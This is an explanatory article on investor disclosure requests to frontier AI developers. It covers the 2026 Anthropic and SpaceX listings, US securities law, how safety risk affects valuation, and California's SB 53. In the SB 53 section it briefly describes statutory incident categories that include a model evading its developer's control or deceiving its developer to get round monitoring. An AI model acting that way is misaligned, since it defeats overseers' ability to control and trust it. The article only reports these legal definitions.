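# What Investors Can Ask Frontier AI Companies to Disclose: Release Plans, Safety Testing and Risk Governance

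## The companies, their shareholders and the rules of disclosure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability for its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, whether or not it has other businesses. Shareholders of these companies face risks that revenue and profit figures barely reflect. A worrying safety test can delay a model by months, a regulator can ban it, or a user can do serious harm with it, and any of these may move the share price. Some shareholders therefore ask the companies to publish more about their release plans, safety tests, boards and past accidents. Companies meet some of these requests and refuse others, sometimes for good reasons. Sensible requests depend on who owns the companies and what American securities law already requires them to publish, since the leading American developers have all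 either listed their shares in the United States or filed to do so.

### Which developers the public can own

For years the public could invest in frontier AI only through four large technology groups: Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All four train their own models but earn most of their money from other businesses, such as advertising, software, retail or cloud computing. Some also own stakes in younger developers. At Anthropic's offering price, Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stock worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

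SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX held its initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 at $135 a share and raised $75 billion, a record at the time. The shares peaked at $201.80 on 16 June and first dropped below the offering price in mid-July, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*. Each share covers the rocket, satellite and AI businesses together, so investors cannot buy into one without the others.

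Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the first listed company whose whole business is frontier AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The public version, with the prospectus, appeared on 26 October. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17%, then lost 8.5% on the second day. On 25 November they closed below $83. They then rose for six straight days, reaching $121.04 on 3 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) valued the company at $1.58 trillion at that price. Because the shares swung so widely in their first two weeks,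 one day's price move is not a reliable measure of how investors judged a piece of safety news.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains private. It said on 8 June that it too had submitted a confidential draft IPO filing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety concerns. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it should be ready in 2027, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported. Until it lists, most people can own part of OpenAI only indirectly, for instance through Microsoft.

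### Owners who did not choose

Many of the people who own these shares never decided to buy them. An index fund commits to holding the shares on a published list, mostly in proportion to each company's size, so its manager has to buy and keep whatever the list's publisher adds. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, a list of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, cannot sell its Anthropic shares just because its manager dislikes a safety report.

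In 2026, very large newly listed companies could join major stock indexes sooner than before. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Other Mega IPOs Denied Fast Index Entry* reported that Nasdaq changed its rules to let them join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of at least three months, and that the index company FTSE Russell cut its own wait to five trading days. Anthropic enters the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. A JPMorgan analyst expected funds to buy more than $12 billion of its shares as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026), while Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) put the figure at roughly $6 billion. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reported that the analytics firm Intropic expected index funds of all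 kinds to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Thirty percent would be close to 300 million shares.

Such buying does not guarantee that the share price will rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the same index in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Critics of fast entry say it makes funds buy before the market has settled on a price. Supporters reply that an index should reflect the current market, including companies already worth a trillion dollars when they go public.

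The publisher of the S&P 500, which some $7.5 trillion of index funds follow, sided with the critics. To join the index, a company must still have been publicly traded for 12 months and have made a profit under standard accounting rules, both in the latest quarter and over the past year, according to Bary's *SpaceX must wait a year to be part of S&P 500*. Anthropic therefore cannot enter before November 2027. The profit test may keep it out for longer, because it made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although most of that was a non-cash charge on its convertible notes. Investors in an S&P 500 fund are still exposed to frontier AI, because the fund holds Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon and, through them, stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

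Pension funds become owners in the same way. New York City's funds, which pay retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people, managed $330 billion at the end of August 2026, of which only about $7 million was exposed to Anthropic. The funds track the Russell 3000, a very broad American index, and a spokesperson for the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, said that they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic entered it, Daily Sabah reported. Levine wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to postpone the listing until the company had dealt with the safety and security risks, but Anthropic went ahead. An owner in Levine's position cannot easily sell and cannot outvote insiders who hold special classes of shares, but can still ask the company questions.

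### What the companies file

Listed American companies use four SEC forms for most of what they tell shareholders. Each form has a list of contents, and much of what investors learn, and when, depends on whether and where a fact appears on those lists.

| Form | When the company files it | Where a risk from a model could appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-1 | Before its first sale of shares to the public, with amendments until the SEC declares it effective | Risk factors (passages on what could harm the company or its shares); management's discussion of the business |
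| 10-K | Once a year, within 60 to 90 days of the year's end, depending on the company | Risk factors; known trends and uncertainties; lawsuits; audited accounts |
| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters, within 40 to 45 days | Changes to the risk factors; new trends; unaudited accounts |
| 8-K | Usually within four business days of an event on the SEC's list | Only if the event fits an item on the list |

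The list of events that require an 8-K matters most to anyone worried about sudden developments. It includes the departure of a chief executive, a bankruptcy and, since late 2023, a cybersecurity incident the company judges material. It does not include an alarming safety test result or a decision to hold back a model. A company may report either voluntarily under a catch-all item, but otherwise it can often wait until its next 10-Q or 10-K. Anthropic's first 10-K, for 2026, is due in early 2027.

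### When a fact is material

Most disclosure duties cover only material information. The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A shareholder had complained that the papers a company sent out before a shareholder vote on its sale omitted how much influence the buyer already had over it. The appeal court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The justices feared that a lower standard would lead anxious managers to bury shareholders in trivial information.

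Most questions about frontier models concern events that may never happen, and the leading case on such events is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a maker of industrial materials, falsely denied three times in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger was announced then sued. Basic argued that talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed on a price and a structure. The Court rejected that test and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be. It cited board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations as signs that a merger was likely. At a frontier developer, the equivalents would be a test result near a danger level the company has set, or a board paper about postponing a release.

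To illustrate the weighing with invented numbers, suppose a company whose only business is AI faces a 10% chance of a long delay to its next model, and the delay would cut its market value by a fifth. The expected loss is 2% of its value, or about $32 billion at Anthropic's value on 3 December. If the same delay would cut a diversified group's value by 2%, the expected loss is 0.2% of the group's value. Courts do not multiply figures like this, and no fixed percentage separates material from immaterial, but the example shows why Alphabet or Amazon can more plausibly call a problem with one model immaterial than Anthropic can.

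A small number of adverse reports can be material to investors. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that reports too few to be statistically significant could not be material, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. An AI developer would therefore have trouble defending a rule that a handful of bad test runs is never material.

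### Silence, half-truths and opinions

A company may lawfully withhold a material fact if it has no duty to disclose it. The Court said in *Basic* that silence does not mislead without such a duty, and it extended this point in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The United Nations' shipping agency had adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel starting in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss how the limit could affect its business. When it announced in 2018 that demand for its tanks had dropped, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose this known trend and that omitting it was fraud.

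The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission does not support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements. The investor has to identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he admits to having had "dessert", but not if he says nothing. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out of its reports a trend it was required to disclose, but shareholders mostly cannot sue over the omission under that rule.

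A frontier developer that never mentions its safety tests is silent, but it has probably told a half-truth if it writes "we test every model before release" and leaves out that its latest model failed the test and was released anyway. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Court held that even a sincere statement of belief may be misleading if it omits facts about how the company reached it. A likely example is a company saying it believes its safeguards are adequate when it has never tested them. Courts usually dismiss phrases such as "we are deeply committed to safety" as too vague for any investor to rely on, so a vague answer gives shareholders little legal protection as well as little information.

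### The prospectus, and what companies say about the future

The law is stricter about a prospectus than about any later document. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement, or left out a material fact that the rules required, when it took effect. Anthropic (2026) gave the effective date as 18 November. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or was even careless, whereas under Rule 10b-5 they must prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Moab's claim failed because it rested on the omission of a trend that the rules required the company to disclose, but leaving such a trend out of a prospectus can be enough for a claim under section 11.

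Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) share this liability unless they can prove that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have a reason to check the text. The Korea Times reported that bankers complained Anthropic had rushed the work, with banks receiving a corrected filing at around 2 a.m. and having several hours to approve it. The error concerned the price range and the number of shares, so it isn't evidence that the account of safety risks was faulty, but the episode suggests that outside checkers had little time.

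Section 11 gives limited protection to people who buy shares after the offering. It measures losses from no higher than the offering price, so someone who buys Anthropic at $121 and sells at $90 has lost nothing that it covers. Buyers must also show that their own shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). According to The Tech Portal, employees could sell up to 10% of their existing holdings from the first day of trading. Once those shares mix with the new ones, an index fund that buys on the open market in December will probably struggle to prove which kind it holds. The registration statement carries the strongest guarantee, but index funds, which have no choice about buying, may have the weakest claim under it.

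The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a listed company from liability in private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled the statement as such and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, where buyers have no record of earlier forecasts to judge the new ones against. Courts give some weight to specific warnings in a prospectus, but lawyers still have good reason to keep a release timetable out of an S-1.

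The exclusion ends with the offering. Anthropic can now publish a planned release window, with warnings, on much the same terms as Alphabet, so fear of lawsuits is now a weaker reason for not publishing one. The protection can cover a plan, such as "we plan to test the next model for six weeks", but it does not cover statements about the past or present, such as "we tested the last one for six weeks", which have to be true.

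### Private answers and public requests

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, limits what a listed company can tell investors in private meetings. If a senior official, or anyone who regularly speaks to investors for the company, deliberately gives material non-public information to an investment manager, an analyst or a shareholder who may trade on it, the company must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within a day. The company may share such information privately with someone who has agreed to keep it confidential, but that person then generally cannot trade until it is public, and few fund managers want that restriction.

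The rule does not bind private companies. In October, during its last weeks as a private company, Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event, and within about a week some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of it from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Now that Anthropic is public, it would have to disclose such details to everyone at once. OpenAI can still selectively brief the investors in a private funding round, though the ban on fraud applies to it as well.

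Investors may ask for much more than companies must disclose. A company must file the required forms, report the listed events on time and avoid falsehoods and half-truths. An investor may ask for anything, including the criteria for delaying a release, the number of days outside testers had with a model, or a count of serious incidents. The company may decline, and it should withhold some details, such as how a security system works or how to get round a safeguard. But a company that declines because the information is "not material" has addressed only its legal duty, not whether the information would help shareholders or how much it would cost to publish. Regulation FD gives a company grounds to refuse a private briefing but not a public statement, so a request should normally ask for publication. If the company replies with a date, a number or a description of a procedure, the rules on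 falsehoods and half-truths apply to that reply, even though no form required it.

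## How safety and governance risks change the value of a share

A share is a claim on the cash a company will produce for its owners. A safety problem lowers the value of that claim if it reduces the cash, delays it, makes it less likely to arrive, or leads investors to demand a higher return. Anthropic's prospectus describes these dangers in its risk factors, which fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

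### From a safety problem to a loss

Frontier developers earn much of their money from their newest products. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a developer holds back its next model because of a worrying test result, customers may move to a competitor that has released one. A model can also be suspended after release, as Claude Fable 5 was.

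OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases would not undermine the company's revenue growth, because the models already on sale can do so much, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Her claim is more plausible if every developer slows down, since customers then have nothing newer to buy. A company that slows down alone risks losing more revenue, because its customers can switch to a competitor's newer model.

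Fixed costs make any revenue shortfall more damaging. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its computing costs stay the same regardless of usage. The company therefore warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* put Anthropic's commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. If revenue had been 15% lower and costs had stayed the same, that profit would have disappeared.

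Safeguards also take time and money. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. But safeguards bring in business too. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which has invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic for its clients, said companies that let AI agents into their systems care a lot about safety. He called it "one of the core reasons that we own it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. If he is right, Anthropic would lose more customers after a serious accident than a developer that had never sold itself on safety. Losing even a few could hurt, because its five largest customers bring in 25% of its revenue.

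People harmed by a model may sue, and Anthropic says it may be unable to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Governments can also restrict sales, and may do so because a developer is cautious as well as because it is careless. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon usually reserves that label for companies tied to hostile governments. A California judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation in August, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September.

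Lenders charge more interest when they see more risk. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, which is repaid after its other debt, seems to yield around 8.5%. Those figures reflect the company's youth and huge commitments as well as any worry about safety. An accident would still make borrowing more expensive when the company most needed cash.

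A developer can also suffer from an accident it had no part in. Anthropic warned that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a stake in how carefully OpenAI and xAI test their models, although they have no standing to question OpenAI.

Governance affects the share price because it determines who decides how much risk to take. At Anthropic, a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, so other investors cannot force a change if they think the company is taking too much or too little risk. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his company valuations, wants a "much larger discount" in return, The Business Times reported. Anthropic has about $250 billion to spend, so a weak share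 price may do little to change management's priorities, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. Anthropic's listed risks also include Dario Amodei's reputation, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### What a small yearly chance of ruin does to the price

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a share brings its owner $5 in cash over the next year, the cash grows by 4% a year forever (*g*), and investors want a return of 9% a year (*r*). Suppose also that each year there is a constant chance, *h*, of a disaster that leaves shareholders with nothing. Then:

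value = cash flow / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

Later payments are larger because of growth, but the required return discounts them more heavily. The chance of ruin lowers their value further, because each payment arrives only if the company survives until then. Adding up the resulting values of all future payments gives the formula, which is exact if cash arrives continuously and a close approximation if it arrives once a year.

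| Yearly chance of total loss (*h*) | Chance of surviving ten years | Value as a multiple of cash flow | Value of the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 | $100 |
| 0.2% | 98% | 19.2 | $96 |
| 2% | 82% | 14.3 | $71 |

A 0.2% yearly chance that the company loses all its value barely lowers the value of a share, but a 2% chance lowers it by more than a quarter. In the formula, a 4% yearly chance of losing half the company's value has the same effect as a 2% chance of losing all of it.

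Now suppose investors know only that *h* is either 0.2% or 2%, with even odds. The share is worth about $96 at the lower rate and $71 at the higher one, so they should value it at the average, about $84. If the company publishes test results that show which rate is correct, the price will move to one of those two values. The average of the two possible prices is still $84, so the benefit of publishing has to come from better decisions.

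Some of those decisions concern safeguards. A safeguard might cost 15% of the company's cash flow and remove nine-tenths of the danger. If *h* is 2%, it raises the share's value from $71 to $82. If *h* is 0.2%, it lowers the value from $96 to $85, because there was little danger to remove. A board that did not know which was true would narrowly decide against the safeguard, since the share is worth $83 on average with it and $84 without. A board that knew would adopt it only when *h* was 2%, and the average would rise to $89. The gain of about $5 a share comes entirely from learning that *h* is 2%, because learning that it is 0.2% would not change the board's decision.

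In practice, the board may already know more than outsiders do, and publication then lets shareholders check whether the board acted on what it knew. Publication also helps later buyers, such as an index fund that has to buy next month and would otherwise pay $84 for a share worth $71. Sellers lose what the fund saves, so some existing owners have a reason to prefer that the company not publish. Whether the company itself benefits from publishing depends on its actual *h*. If that is 0.2%, its shares sell for $12 less than they are worth for as long as investors cannot tell it from a more dangerous company.

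Analysts treat disclosure as a way to narrow a range of estimates, although no safety test produces a value for *h*. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. PitchBook did not yet know, for instance, whether the founders would control the votes.

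Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, in valuing Anthropic, Damodaran allowed for a 10% chance that the company would fail and lose half its value, which lowers his estimate by about 5%. He also set its cost of capital at 9.74%, against a median of 9.16% for American companies. With 4% growth and no *h*, that gap would lower a share's value by about a tenth, though he did not say how much of the gap was related to safety.

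Regulation seems to cost Anthropic more than the risk of outright failure in Damodaran's figures. His assumptions about the company's product mix imply an operating margin of 32.5%, but his valuation uses 27.5%, which NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure Would 'Put Kim Jong Un To Shame'* described as the margin after the likely impact of regulation. If regulation explains the whole gap, it takes about 15% of long-run operating profit. He later cut his estimate by roughly $100 billion for higher computing costs and heavier regulation together, and arrived at $77 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. His scenarios run from minus $373 billion, with weak revenue and harsh regulation, to $4.04 trillion. A few percent for failure is small compared with that range, so investors can learn little about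 what safety is worth from the headline valuation.

### Which risks an investor can spread

Investors can limit some of these losses by owning shares in many companies. If customers leave Anthropic for Google after a safety failure, an investor who also owns Alphabet recovers part of the loss. A lawsuit against one developer mostly hurts that developer. But if an accident leads governments to restrict all frontier models, or damages the wider economy, the rest of the portfolio falls too.

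An investor could lose far more from an AI accident's effect on its whole portfolio than from its shares in the developer. New York City's pension funds had about $7 million in Anthropic before the offering, which they would lose if the company became worthless. If an AI accident took 1% off everything they own, they would lose $3.3 billion, about 470 times as much. A fund like this has more reason to ask what a developer does to prevent a disaster that spreads beyond the company than about the next quarter's sales.

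In standard finance theory, investors do not earn a higher return for bearing a risk they could have avoided by diversifying, so a danger to one company does not change *r*. It still lowers the share price through *h*, because it reduces the cash that owners can expect. A danger to the whole market lowers the price through *h* and also raises *r*, because the loss comes when other investments are doing badly.

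Investors' risk is harder to spread in frontier AI than in most industries, because the companies own and supply one another. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quoted. If Anthropic failed, Google and Amazon could each lose a large customer and the value of their stake at the same time. Yeni Şafak reported that if AI earns less than expected, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

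AI companies' shares already tend to fall together. When Anthropic fell on its second day of trading, SpaceX was down more than 6%, Nvidia and Meta more than 3% and Amazon 2%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*. Reuters blamed high valuations and heavy spending, so the falls provide little evidence about safety risks. But they suggest that owning several AI companies would give limited protection against a shock to all of them.

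### What share prices have shown so far

Researchers usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They estimate how the share would normally have moved, given the market and its own past behaviour, and attribute the rest of its movement around the event to the news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did this for 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and for 36 releases by other developers. It compared shares that are highly exposed to AI with shares that are not. The table shows how much more the highly exposed shares returned on average, after adjusting for the overall market.

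| Trading days around the release | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day before to day after | 1.09% | 0.29% |
| Release day and day after | 0.68% | 0.19% |
| Release day to five days after | 1.23% | 0.71% |

Investors seem to value a new frontier model more than an ordinary one. About 0.4 percentage points of the difference appeared on the day before the release, perhaps because of leaks or advance announcements. If a release adds value, losing one should reduce it, but the study did not test that. Its results also cover a broad group of exposed companies, so we cannot use them to estimate how a delay would affect the developer's own shares.

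News about AI can also push shares down. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that shares in service vendors, whose revenue the technology threatened most directly, fell the most in the three days around a piece of AI-agent news on 24 February 2026. The paper calls this result exploratory. Trading volume rose almost as much in the comparison group as among the vendors (0.70 against 0.73 on a logarithmic scale), so the day may have been unusual for other reasons.

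These studies cover releases and product news, so they do not measure how a ban or an accident affects a share price. Anthropic had no public share price when the Pentagon acted against it, and OpenAI still has none. Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices also respond to news about everything else they sell, which makes the effect of news about one model hard to isolate. The release study used up to 250 earlier trading days to estimate normal returns, and Anthropic will not have that much history until about November 2027.

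For now, the best evidence of how investors weigh safety is what they said and paid around Anthropic's offering. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would demand a substantial discount if the developers' warnings were true. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, saw "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders". He later said that orders for Anthropic's shares were 10 to 20 times the number on offer and that Altimeter had bid for $5 billion of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Altimeter Capital Says Anthropic IPO ‘10-20 Times Oversubscribed,’ Bets $5B*.

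Anthropic then sold its shares above the range it had first marketed. That makes a large safety discount less likely but does not rule one out, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if buyers had thought AI harmless. Earlier in the year, though, Anthropic looked cheap for its growth. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, Tunguz valued it at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year, with growth of 165%, while the software company Palantir stood at 49 times with growth of 62%. He gave the risk of new AI rules as just one of four reasons for the lower multiple, along with Anthropic's need for capital, its uncertain profits and its erratic growth.

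Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) published a satirical version of the risk factor six weeks before the real one appeared. In it, the company warns that its products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization" and calls this an acceptable consequence of a noble mission. It also invites investors to work out its "terminal value", then decides that "terminal" is the wrong word. The joke touches on a real problem, because terminal value is the part of a valuation that covers the distant future. In the example above, with no chance of ruin, about three-fifths of the share's value comes from cash more than ten years away. The actual prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi complained that it did so only briefly and treated most failures of AI control as ordinary business problems.

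### Whether anyone can price extinction

Some people doubt that the risk of human extinction can affect share prices. If AI kills everyone, as thezvi remarked in passing, "the stock and the bond perform identically", so the risk gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* argued that the shares could also be worthless in the best future, if AI makes everyone so rich that money stops mattering.

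The risk of human extinction lowers the value of an asset more the later it pays out, because nothing pays out after extinction. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. If the chance is exactly 10%, spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 1.05% a year. A bond that repays everything in one year then loses about 1% of its value, and one that repays everything in ten years loses 10%. If the same yearly risk continues after that, the share in the example loses 17%. An investor who believed Hubinger should therefore pay less for shares, especially those whose profits are far in the future.

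It is doubtful that real investors behave this way. People who expect either disaster or enormous wealth have less reason to save, so inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise when AI advances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examined yields on inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds around model releases. Yields fell by 7 to 10 hundredths of a percentage point after releases of closed models, which only the developer can run in full, and rose by 7 to 9 hundredths after releases of open models, which anyone can download. The p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 for closed models and from 0.08 to 0.19 for open ones, so chance could explain much of this, and the results do not show that investors expect the end of the world.

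Safety information is useful to investors, even though the objection is right that a share price is a poor gauge of extinction risk. Most of the losses described above happen while markets are still operating. Weak safeguards that could one day allow a catastrophe can also lead to a data breach or a ban next year, so an investor who leaves extinction out of the calculation still has good reason to ask how a developer tests its models.

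### Harm that falls on other people

Another objection is that shareholders do not pay for the harm their company does to others. This is partly true, in part because the law limits their losses to what they invested. As the possible damage grows, the share price can reflect a smaller fraction of it. If a model from a company worth $1.58 trillion, Anthropic's value on 3 December, did $5 trillion of damage, other people would bear more than two-thirds of the cost even if the shareholders lost everything.

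Smaller harms lower a developer's share price through lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. Larger harms affect universal owners, investors who own shares in nearly every company, through their other holdings. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a developer saves $1 billion by cutting its safety tests but causes expected damage of $5 billion to other listed companies. The fund gains $10 million from its stake in the developer and loses an expected $50 million on its other shares. An investor who owns only the developer's shares gains without bearing that loss, so the two shareholders can reasonably disagree about whether the developer should cut the tests.

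The argument for universal owners leaves out harm to people who own no shares and harm that never shows up in company profits. Fund managers also compete on low fees and on keeping close to an index, so a manager who pays for research into AI safety bears the full expense while rival funds share the benefit. The fund in the example also gains when AI makes other companies more productive, so it would lose from needless delays. When AI only moves revenue from one company to another, as seemed possible for service vendors after the February news, the fund may come out about even. Its clearest interest is in preventing damage that destroys value across the market, and it needs information about safeguards and testing to judge whether a delay is worthwhile.

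## What the companies already have to publish

If investors request information that a company already publishes, the company can refuse by sending them a link. Anyone drafting a request therefore needs to know what developers must publish, what they must report only to officials, and what they may keep private. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on frontier models, and the SEC's general rules cover some AI risks too.

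### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI exceed the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model.

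California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report (enacted text copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using one extensively in its own work. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

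Developers set their own standards, though. SB 53 requires them to follow their frameworks, so a company can make compliance easier by promising less. A company could apparently also loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change up to 30 days later. Investors should save dated copies of each framework, since the act does not require companies to keep old versions online.

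Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. It gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may put all this in a system card.

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Suppose it starts using a model for its own research in February and releases it in June. California officials would probably receive a summary of the risks from internal use by May, but the developer would not have to publish a transparency report until June. If a bad test result led it to cancel the release, it would never have to publish a report on that model.

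The act also addresses public safety rather than shareholders' losses. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so the act would not cover a fault that drove away half of a company's customers but endangered nobody.

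### What California's officials learn

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

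SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a foreign government stole Anthropic's best model and nobody was hurt, Anthropic would probably not have to report the theft under SB 53. It might still have to file an 8-K, because the theft would be a cybersecurity incident.

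Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a shareholder cannot get them from the state. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so investors will not be able to tell from it which company had which incident. The act does not stop a company from publishing its own incident count or a shortened version of its report.

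SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law. But a developer that could once have stayed silent about its testing now has to make statements about it, and investors may be able to bring a securities claim if those statements are half-truths.

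### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment made it a close copy of SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing, revenue and harm. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes a New York test of $100 million in computing costs and a harm threshold of 100 people, but neither is in the amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

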